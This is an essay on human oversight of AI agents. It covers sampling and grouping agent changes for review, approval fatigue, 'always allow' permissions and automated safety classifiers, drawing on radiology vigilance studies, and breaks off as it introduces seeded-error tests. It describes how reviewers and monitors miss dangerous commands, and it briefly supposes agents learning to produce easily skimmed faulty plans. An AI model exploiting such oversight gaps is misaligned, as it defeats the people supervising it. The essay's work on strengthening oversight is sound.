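Manufacturers have long had the same problem with goods. During the Second World War, the US military could not test every bullet, because testing destroys it, but sending out untested ammunition was dangerous. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the military used a method that the engineers Dodge and Romig had made popular. An inspector tests a random sample from a *lot*, or batch of goods, and uses the result to decide whether to accept the whole lot.

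A reviewer who checks a small sample will often miss rare errors. Suppose two of 100 changes are bad and the reviewer inspects ten at random. There is a 90/100 chance that the sample leaves out the first bad change and, if it does, an 89/99 chance that it also leaves out the second. The sample therefore leaves out both about 81% of the time and includes at least one only 19% of the time. If the reviewer recognises 70% of the bad changes she sees, her chance of catching at least one falls to about 14%. She would need to inspect 78 of the 100 changes to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad change in the sample.

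The same sample is much better at finding common errors:

| Bad changes among 100 | Chance that a random sample of 10 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 25 of the 100 changes were bad, a random sample of ten would still contain no bad ones about one time in 20. NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not for estimating its quality.

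The method also assumes that some defects are tolerable. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has the inspector choose an "acceptable quality level", a percentage of defective items at which the procedure will still accept most lots. Tolerating some defects makes sense for misplaced commas in help articles, but not for permanent deletions of customer records.

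The standard also has rules for changing the amount of inspection, and a review queue could borrow them. Inspection tightens as soon as two lots fail within five consecutive lots, and returns to normal after five in a row pass. It may be relaxed after ten lots pass with few defects and production is steady, but a single failed lot returns it to normal. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, acceptance stops until someone corrects the cause. For an AI agent, a new model or rewritten instructions would be a good reason to treat production as no longer steady.

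### When the changes share a cause

An agent's errors are often correlated. Suppose a shop asks an agent to convert the weights in fifty product records from kilograms to grams, and the agent multiplies by 100 instead of 1,000. A 12-kilogram parcel becomes 1,200 grams, and the other 49 records are wrong in the same way, so a reviewer who carefully checks any one record will find the mistake.

The next table compares two bundles of fifty changes. In both bundles, each change has a 1% chance of being wrong. The errors are independent in one bundle, while in the other a single cause makes all fifty changes right or all fifty wrong.

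| | Independent errors | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bundle contains an error | 39.5% | 1% |
| Average number of bad changes when it does | 1.3 | 50 |
| Average number of bad changes over many bundles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that one random inspection hits a bad change, if there is one | 2.5% | 100% |
| Good changes lost by rejecting a bad bundle | About 49 | None |

When fifty changes share a cause, one decision is enough because the reviewer is judging the same thing each time. But if she misses a mistake, she lets through fifty errors, so she should use some of the time she saved to check one of the changes more closely. Reading five more would probably add little, since whatever hid the mistake in the first is likely to hide it in the others.

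Changes therefore belong in one bundle when they have a common cause, meaning that the agent followed the same instruction and made the same edit in the same kind of place. It is not enough that the changes have similar risk scores, are in the same folder or were made on the same afternoon. The Department of Defense standard similarly requires each lot of goods, as far as practicable, to contain items of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time.

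Grouping by cause also makes sampling more efficient. Suppose 100 changes come from four instructions, 25 from each, and the agent misunderstood one instruction, so all 25 resulting changes are wrong. A reviewer who checks ten changes at random from the whole set has about a 5% chance of seeing none of the wrong ones. Checking one change from each group is certain to reveal a wrong one and takes only four checks.

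Approving changes as a group can let errors through when a change only appears to belong. Suppose one of the fifty products, a small lamp, already had its weight in grams. The rule that is correct for the others turns its 500 into 500,000, so the lamp is now listed at half a tonne. A reviewer who checks a typical record won't see this, and a random sample of ten would include the lamp only one time in five. Software can find many such exceptions by comparing each change with the rest of its group. It can then send the reviewer any change whose old value, new value or surrounding text looks different, as a separate decision.

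### Grouped software updates

Programmers already group routine updates to *dependencies*, the pieces of software that their programs use but other people maintain. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate open a pull request when a new version appears. These bots follow fixed rules and aren't AI agents, but they flood review queues much as AI agents do.

Developers who used Dependabot asked for something close to the common-cause rule. In *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), 29 survey respondents wanted grouped updates, partly because some projects release many packages together under one version number. They also wanted the bot to combine "safe" updates and leave "unsafe" ones separate for more careful review.

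Dependabot's grouping feature became generally available in 2023. GitHub's *A faster way to manage version updates with Dependabot* (2023) explains that some related packages have to change together, so separate pull requests could leave them with mismatched versions. Since February 2026, Dependabot can also combine updates to the same package in several folders, as described in GitHub's *Dependabot can group updates by dependency name across multiple directories* (2026). Teams can exclude named packages from a group, which GitHub suggests for updates that need closer scrutiny.

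Changes are sometimes grouped by when they arrive rather than by a common cause. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2026) gives the example of GCToolkit, an open-source Java library where Dependabot had made 92 of the 578 saved changes. The project switched from daily checks to a monthly schedule, with all the updates for each package system in one pull request. If each of ten updates had a 5% chance of breaking the tests, about 40% of groups of ten would fail, and someone would then have to find out which update was responsible.

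Two features of Dependabot would also work well for AI changes. Dependabot doesn't hold security fixes for the monthly group, so batching routine updates doesn't delay urgent ones. It also waits at least three days before proposing an ordinary new version, because someone may discover in that time that the release is broken or malicious. A delay can improve a decision if new information is likely to arrive.

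Grouping reduces the number of requests, but none of these sources measures whether it leads people to stop more or fewer bad updates. Merge rates don't show this either. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) found that the nf-core scientific software projects merged 98.46% of Renovate's pull requests, half of them within about ten hours, but that could reflect good updates, careless approval or both.

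### A specimen digest of 40 changes

A digest that arrives after the changes have taken effect is a form of *asynchronous oversight*. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses this term for periodic review of what a system has done, with any correction made later. With a weekly digest, a mistake is live for an average of three and a half days before the digest arrives, and it stays live until someone reads the digest. Such digests suit only changes that someone can easily undo.

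No published experiment seems to have tested how many bad AI changes people catch in a digest, or whether they catch more when they decide on each change separately. The example below is therefore based on the arithmetic above and on evidence from related tasks. It covers a week of edits to a shop's help articles, all of which a risk score has already rated low-risk.

```
HELP ARTICLES: CHANGES BY THE AI AGENT, 23-29 NOVEMBER 2026
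40 changes: 2 on hold, 38 live

ON HOLD (the old text is still live)

1. Article "Closed mailboxes"
   - We closed help@shop.example in May.
   + We closed support@shop.example in May.
   Why on hold: in the other 21 articles, the words "Email us at"
   come before the address.
   [Approve]  [Reject]  [Open article]

2. Article "Trade returns"
   - link to /trade-returns
   + link to /returns
   Why on hold: the other 11 links led to /returns-2024.
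   [Approve]  [Reject]  [Open article]

LIVE

A. New contact address: 21 identical changes
   - Email us at help@shop.example
   + Email us at support@shop.example
   [See all 21, with an undo button for each]  [Undo all 21]

B. Broken link to the returns page: 11 identical changes
   - link to /returns-2024
   + link to /returns
   [See all 11, with an undo button for each]  [Undo all 11]

C. Spelling: 6 unrelated changes
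   your adress        ->  your address         [Undo]
   you will recieve   ->  you will receive     [Undo]
   a seperate box     ->  a separate box       [Undo]
   the delivary fee   ->  the delivery fee     [Undo]
   within 14 dyas     ->  within 14 days       [Undo]
   the returns form   ->  the returns from     [Undo]

IF NOBODY ANSWERS
   On hold: both changes lapse on 14 December. The old text stays.
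   Live: all 38 changes stay, marked "not reviewed". Undo works
   until 31 December.
   After two unanswered digests, the agent's new changes will wait
   for approval.
```

The counts add up to 40, so the reader can see that the digest includes every change. The counts should come from the system's log, not from the agent's description of its work.

The exceptions come first because reviewers tend to pay most attention to the top of a list. In the article about closed mailboxes, the agent replaced one address with the other, as it did in 21 other articles, but here the edit made a true sentence false. A program can detect the different wording around the address without understanding the sentence. It would miss an exception with the usual wording, so the reviewer may still want to open a few of the 21 at random.

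Within each of groups A and B, software has checked that every change replaces the same text with the same new text, so one diff can represent the whole group. The six spelling changes have no common cause, so each needs its own line. The last one is a mistake, which a single line reading "6 spelling corrections" would have hidden.

Printing these diffs matters because many people won't open a list that is one click away, just as they won't open folded files. Summaries don't make up for this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who checked an agent's work from a list of its steps with summaries in between missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

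An undo button should reverse the agent's edit without erasing anything a colleague has written since, and should show both versions if they conflict. It can't reverse effects the edit has already had, such as customers writing to a wrong address.

Many digests will go unread, so there needs to be a rule for unanswered ones. If the log recorded an unanswered digest as 38 approvals, the agent's record would improve whenever its reviewer was away, and a risk score might then send even fewer of its changes to a person. Marking the changes "not reviewed" prevents this. The two exceptions expire without taking effect because they are the changes most likely to be wrong.

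An experiment on single approvals could be adapted to test digests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions by time and the other organised them around their combined effect. A test of digests could give two groups the same 40 changes, either in a plain list or grouped by cause, and count how many planted errors each group stops.

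### "Always allow" as a bundle without end

Current agents rarely offer bundles of this kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, along with research papers and add-ons, up to April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask a person for approval while the agent works. The survey relied mainly on public documents, so it may have missed some features.

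| What the person approves | Examples |
|---|---|
| One command or one call to another service | Claude Code, Manus, ChatGPT |
| A change to a file, shown as a diff | Claude Code, Devin |
| A plan for the whole task | Devin |
| Wider permissions for the agent | Gemini CLI, Codex |
| Several related actions together | IsolateGPT (a research system) |

Approval requests are by far most commonly for a single command, and the prompt often shows little else. The person's options for responding vary more. Some systems offer only "allow" and "deny". LangChain also lets the person edit an action before approving it, and Devin accepts comments on a plan. Cursor lets administrators allow an action, warn about it, require an extra approval step or block it.

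The most common arrangement lets the reviewer apply an answer to later matching commands, usually with a button labelled "always allow". That button also creates a bundle, but the bundle has no fixed size, and most of the commands in it don't exist yet when the reviewer approves it. If each matching command independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that the bundle includes at least one harmful command reaches 95% after about 300 commands.

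The commands that a single rule allows may also have little in common. A rule for the project's code formatter covers one routine job, but a rule for any command beginning with `python` covers every Python program, including one that deletes the user's files.

Permissions granted this way tend to grow. Wang and colleagues found that most systems let users widen an agent's permissions during a session but not narrow them, and none showed users how far those permissions had grown. An "always allow" permission would be safer if users could see exactly what it covered and cancel it from a list, and if it expired after a set time or number of uses.

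Broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. The figure is 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules such as "anything in Python", which the paper describes as nearly equivalent. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The paper also reports that 62% had either skipped all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

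In Anthropic's "auto mode", an AI classifier checks actions instead of a person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this mode keeps narrow allow rules but suspends broad ones, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Like a careless user of "always allow", the classifier sometimes took an earlier approval as consent for a similar but harmful action and let it through.

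Frequent, uninformative prompts help push people towards blanket approval, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). It examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These figures can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

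People can also decide in advance by writing rules that allow or block actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares this approach with two others. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. In one condition, they approved or denied every action. In another, they wrote four standing rules before the agent began, which determined whether each action ran, was blocked or needed approval. In the third, a model allowed eight actions and left people to decide the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. With only 18 actions, participants had little time to grow tired of prompts, so the experiment can't show how the three designs compare over hundreds of prompts.

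### Why people reject plans more often than commands

A plan is also a bundle, since approving it means accepting many steps at once. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Its earlier post on auto mode gave 93% for prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely, and they may well think harder about a plan than about the latest in a long series of commands.

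The figures don't show that people spot danger better in plans than in single commands, because someone may reject a safe plan for using the wrong library, doing too much or not doing what the request was meant to achieve. Rejecting a plan is an easy way to steer the agent at that stage. By the time single commands appear, the user has often settled these questions, so nearly all the commands may deserve approval.

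Plans also contain more to object to. Suppose a user would reject any single step 3% of the time, and would reject a plan if it contained at least one such step. If each plan had 16 independent steps, the user would reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). People could therefore reject 3% of single commands and 39% of plans even if they gave each step of a plan no more attention than they give a single command.

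A harmful detail may not appear in the plan. "Remove customers who have not ordered since 2023" sounds reasonable, and only a preview of the deletion would show that it includes active customers whose order dates were made up. The agent may also depart from an approved plan when a step fails.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of the plans or prompts were dangerous, so neither percentage measures how often people caught dangerous ones. It tested 1,053 people on dangerous commands but reports no such test for plans. A fair comparison would hide the same harmful step in a plan for some people and in a single prompt for others, then count how often each group stopped it. It would also include harmless plans and prompts to measure false alarms.

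## How judgement shifts over a long run of approvals

Reviewers may judge the hundredth request of an afternoon differently from the first. Two large bodies of evidence on this seem at first to conflict. Testers who approved a coding agent's commands caught fewer dangerous ones the longer they worked. Experts reading breast X-rays got faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no clear drop in cancer detection.

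### One dangerous command among many safe ones

For a coding study reported in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

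Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well at any point in a session.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other two numbers here follow from the totals:

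| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which weakens the case for having a person review what the check lets through.

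The experiment used an artificial project, so testers had little to lose by approving a harmful command. Each tester saw only one such command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to show the harmful command. People who click quickly might, for example, have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it gives no false alarm rate for the check or the testers. Nobody can calculate *d′* for either without knowing how many safe commands each stopped. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, though auto mode clearly doesn't do that, since only about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block.

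### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Experts who read screening mammograms also look for rare problems in a long series of mostly harmless items. They decide whether to *recall* each woman for more tests. Recalling a woman who has cancer is a hit, and recalling one who doesn't is a false alarm.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts in England read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. It counted how many cases each expert had read since their last pause of at least 20 minutes.

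| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to 28,400 women. The share of women in whom experts detected cancer did not change significantly.

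That result is consistent with a small loss. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five further cases, which compounds to a fall of about 8% over 200 cases. The margin of error for the 200-case figure runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%, so the study rules out a drop as steep as the one among Anthropic's testers.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) expected experts to tire as they read mammograms. In their trial, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, two experts read every batch. For a random half of the batches, the second expert worked in the opposite order, so that the cases one expert read last were the ones the other read first. The pairs detected cancer in 0.88% of women when their orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same.

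The typical batch had only 35 cases and took less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about long sessions. In the later analysis, recalls fell over a session whether the expert read the batch in its original or reversed order, so the fall can't have come from healthier women being at the end of the list.

Norwegian radiologists did lose some accuracy. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, examined 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The hit and false alarm rates below are theirs, and *d′* and *c* follow from the formulas of signal detection theory:

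| Position in the session | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th case | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 200th case | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

By the 200th case, the radiologists were almost as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue as they had been at the 10th. They had mainly become more reluctant to call anything suspicious.

These hit rates are too high because Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, which leaves out cancers that both radiologists missed. Some centres also seem to have read suspicious cases first, leaving fewer cancers for later in the session. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three cases for that reason, but some of the problem may remain.

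The two countries' results are closer than they look. In Norway, cancers flagged per 1,000 readings fell from 4.0 to 3.6 between the 10th and 200th cases. This 10% drop is well within the margin of error of the English result.

### When a higher threshold is cheap and when it is costly

Suppose two teams each review 10,000 changes, of which 200 are bad. The teams are equally good at telling bad changes from good ones (*d′* = 3), but at the start the cautious team stops anything slightly odd, while the trusting team stops only what looks clearly bad. Over a long session, both teams raise their threshold for stopping a change by 0.3.

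| | *c* | Bad changes stopped (of 200) | Good changes stopped (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious team, early | −0.5 | 195 | 1,555 |
| Cautious team, late | −0.2 | 191 | 949 |
| Trusting team, early | 1.5 | 100 | 13 |
| Trusting team, late | 1.8 | 76 | 5 |

After the shift, the cautious team misses four more bad changes and raises about 600 fewer false alarms, while the trusting team misses 24 more bad changes and raises eight fewer false alarms. The items near the cautious team's threshold are nearly all good, so approving more of them lets few bad changes through. The trusting team already approves everything doubtful, so many of the extra items it approves are bad.

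Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the English experts were in a position similar to the cautious team's. They recalled women with only faint signs of cancer, and about four in five of those recalled in the trial turned out not to have it, so raising the threshold a little would mostly spare healthy women. The same change may have done slightly more harm among the Norwegian radiologists' patients, although the two programmes also screen different populations at different intervals.

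People approving an agent's commands look more like the trusting team, since they refuse only about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. But a higher threshold does not easily explain why the hit rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%. If they refused 3% of safe commands at the start, *c* would have had to rise by about 0.7 to produce that fall. That is roughly four times the shift in Norway, after far fewer decisions.

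The same assumption gives an early *d′* of only 0.9, which is very low for commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. It seems more likely that many testers weren't reading the prompts. If those who did read them stayed as good at spotting danger, the fall from 17% to 5% would mean that testers were reading about 70% fewer prompts than at the start.

### What repetition does to attention

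In 1943, the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a hand move around a blank clock face for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

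Researchers still disagree about its cause. Attention might run out with use, or people might decide the task is no longer worth the effort. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for all the results. They cite a 2026 experiment in which people's thresholds and *lapses* changed over time but their sensitivity did not. A lapse is a response someone makes without taking in what is in front of them, such as approving a prompt unread.

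Mackworth's task also differs from an approval queue because anyone who looked away during a double jump missed it for good, whereas a mammogram or a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone decides. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in real work, including the Norwegian one. Radar operators in 1944 got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, taking breaks when they liked, caught as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes.

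Rarity itself makes people miss more targets. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching displays missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). People who seldom find a target become more willing to answer "no" and stop searching sooner.

Experts do this too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session.

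| | Cancers missed | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the clinic (about 1% had cancer) | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| In the laboratory (50% had cancer) | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The threshold was higher in the clinic, as the theory predicts. Sensitivity also appears to have been lower there, but the estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 cancers, and the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were not too faint to see.

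Some of this effect may come from boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering explained the results better than rarity did in most of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that rarity has no effect of its own, because the evidence against such an effect was often weak.

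*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A permission prompt has the same box and button each time, and "approve" was the right answer to the last fifty. Habituation fits the behaviour of Anthropic's testers best, although the experiment didn't test it against the other explanations.

The term *approval fatigue* can mislead because it implies that rest will solve the problem. A reviewer who has come to believe that prompts are always harmless may keep approving them unread even after a break.

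### Why the testers did so much worse

Rarity alone can't explain the gap between the two groups. Only about one woman in 100 had cancer, yet English screening detected 81% of the cancers found at screening or in the following three years. A dangerous command after 50 safe ones is no rarer. But the experts knew from experience that they would see more cancers, whereas many testers may have had no reason to expect a dangerous command.

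| | Testers approving commands | Experts reading mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Professional testers | Qualified specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year |
| Main job | Finishing a coding task | Deciding whom to recall |
| Pace | Prompts arrived when the agent needed an answer | Experts chose how long to look and when to rest |
| Stakes | None outside the study | A missed cancer could cost a life |
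| Learning of mistakes | None reported | Monthly reviews of missed cancers and yearly tests |
| Second reader | None | A second expert, with others settling disagreements |

The 2024 analysis used only the first reader's decision on each case, so second readers don't explain why the English experts' detection held steady. They do limit the harm when one expert misses something, but a second reviewer who barely reads would add much less. Two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6% of bad changes will together catch about 25%, while two who each catch 85% will catch about 98%.

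Studying images carefully is an expert's main job, whereas testers delayed theirs when they stopped to study a prompt, and this difference probably matters a great deal. Every approval rewarded testers by letting the agent continue. Approving the dangerous command had no visible consequence, so they never found out that they had made a mistake.

Higher stakes could also reduce the decline over time. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe experiments in which greater motivation and interest had this effect. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that laboratory studies exaggerate the vigilance decrement because nobody comes to harm if a participant misses something. By that argument, Anthropic's figures would be too pessimistic for programmers working on systems they care about. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is a guess.

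An approval queue can resemble either setting. A lawyer who sets aside an hour to judge an agent's edits works much like a mammogram reader. A programmer who has to approve commands while trying to fix something else is in the testers' position, even if they are as skilled and well-intentioned as the lawyer.

### Fewer requests, longer sessions and deliberate friction

Sending reviewers fewer requests should reduce both habituation and the rarity of dangerous requests, provided the requests left out are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. If a rule automatically approves 800 harmless ones, the reviewer sees 10 dangerous requests among the remaining 200, or 5% instead of 1%.

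A check that removes the dangerous requests has the opposite effect. If it blocks nine of the ten and a person reviews everything else, she has to find one dangerous request among 991. She would do better to review the requests the check blocked, because dangerous ones are common there and she could also approve any safe command blocked by mistake.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for making dangerous items seem less rare. The researchers added displays containing a known target to a search task and gave feedback after each one. People then found more of the real targets, but the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the added ones.

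The evidence on session length is mixed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish. Backmann and colleagues, whose radiologists lost some accuracy, suggest stopping after about 60 or 70. Neither study randomly assigned people to long or short sessions.

The English experts' recall rate was higher after a break. It started at about 5% after at least eight hours away and 4.7% after a pause of 20 minutes or more, then fell again as they worked. A break seems to lower the threshold for recall, which brings more false alarms but, in these data, no clear gain in cancers found. A team approving irreversible changes might still want that extra suspicion, but a team correcting help articles would probably find it a nuisance.

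Rotating reviewers between tasks is often suggested, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. The trial that reversed the order of mammograms comes closest, since the reversal was meant to ensure that somebody fresh saw each case. Reversing the order made no difference, but the experts' detection wasn't falling noticeably anyway. Rotation might do more for people who have stopped reading prompts.

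Deliberate friction makes approval slower or harder. In the experiments that Becker and colleagues review, the simplest version, a delay before the person can respond, did not stop people from missing rare targets, and telling them which parts of the display they had not looked at did not either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the same series of seven remedies, in which forced slowing and working in pairs both failed. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

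A delay gives reviewers time to think but no reason to do so. A task that requires reading the request, such as typing the number of records it will delete, may work better, though these experiments didn't test that. The task also has to be rare. Adding ten seconds to each of 100 requests would take nearly 17 minutes, and reviewers would soon learn to type the number without thinking. If only five of those requests could do lasting damage, the task would take less than a minute if limited to them.

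Some mistaken approvals may come from pressing the key too soon rather than from failing to see a problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "no target" can fall into the habit of pressing that key before they have finished deciding. Letting reviewers take back an approval for a short period would catch some of these slips, if the system waits that long before acting.

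### The case for designing around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues believe that piecemeal fixes won't be enough. They argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision needs. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails.

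They give several reasons to expect this with AI agents. The user has more output to check than anyone can read, and has to supervise the agent while pursuing a goal. As people hand over more of the work, they also lose the knowledge they need to recognise a bad change. A programmer using an agent to write in an unfamiliar language may never acquire that knowledge.

Reviewer fatigue could also affect the agent itself, because developers often train systems on signs of human approval. If a tired reviewer approves a fluent but faulty plan, training may reward it as a success and lead the agent to produce more plans that are easy to skim. Later reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk, not a measured effect.

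One proposal is to give reviewers' needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. Developers would limit what agents can do without permission, group related actions for review, and sometimes ask reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers would enforce breaks, split long shifts among several people, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also drop targets that reward volume and bar people from granting approvals they stand to gain from.

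One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They accept that better tools are part of the solution, but argue that better explanations won't be enough, because tired people don't read them closely and an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

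In the mammogram studies, experts made 200 similar decisions in a row without a large loss of accuracy, so repetition doesn't inevitably ruin judgement. This is evidence against the broadest form of Mitchell and colleagues' claim. But the experts were interpreting the images themselves, which kept their skills in use, and their employers already provided much of what the paper recommends, including training, audits and control over breaks. Nobody has tested the full set of measures on people supervising agents. Some of the measures also have drawbacks that the paper acknowledges. Tracking how long reviewers take, for instance, is a form of workplace surveillance.

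### The case for automating routine approvals

Anthropic instead concludes that if people rarely read approval prompts, software should answer most of them. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

The experiment strongly supports this argument. Even if its advantage were half as large outside the test environment, the check would still stop several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and it doesn't get worse after 50 prompts. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users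 chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for matters that need no human judgement, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They disagree about what happens to the remaining reviewers. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user may have seen no prompts for hours, and must now take over while the agent keeps attempting actions that the check flags as risky. Bainbridge's irony implies that this user will be poorly prepared, but habituation implies the reverse, because people are more likely to read a prompt that rarely appears.

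Whichever is right, a high-stakes change shouldn't appear in the same kind of prompt that people have learned to click through. If an agent's change would delete 1,312 customer records, the request could wait for a scheduled session, open with a preview of those records, and go to someone assigned to make decisions during that session.

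## Testing whether a review queue catches errors

Moving the riskiest requests into scheduled sessions may get people to read them, but an organisation still has to find out whether its reviewers stop the bad ones. The queue's log isn't enough to determine this, because each of the usual figures could have either a harmless or a worrying explanation.

| Trend in the log | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
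|---|---|---|
| Approval rate rises | A new model makes fewer mistakes | Reviewers click "approve" out of habit |
| Time per item falls | The lawyer knows the contract and goes straight to the altered clause | She no longer checks the clauses that depend on it |
| Edit rate falls | The AI's drafts need fewer corrections | Physicians send drafts without reading them properly |
| Comments become rarer | The agent now follows the naming rules that reviewers used to mention | Reviewers have stopped looking for problems |

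Several figures together can still be ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code in 2025. As their approval rate rose, their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Much of that time was probably spent waiting. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall.

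Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these figures best, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the agents received updates that year, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, so they could not rule out that the code had improved.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are catching errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

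### How to seed errors

Seeded errors, or seeds, give a more direct test, because the organisation knows in advance which changes are bad. The method has five steps:

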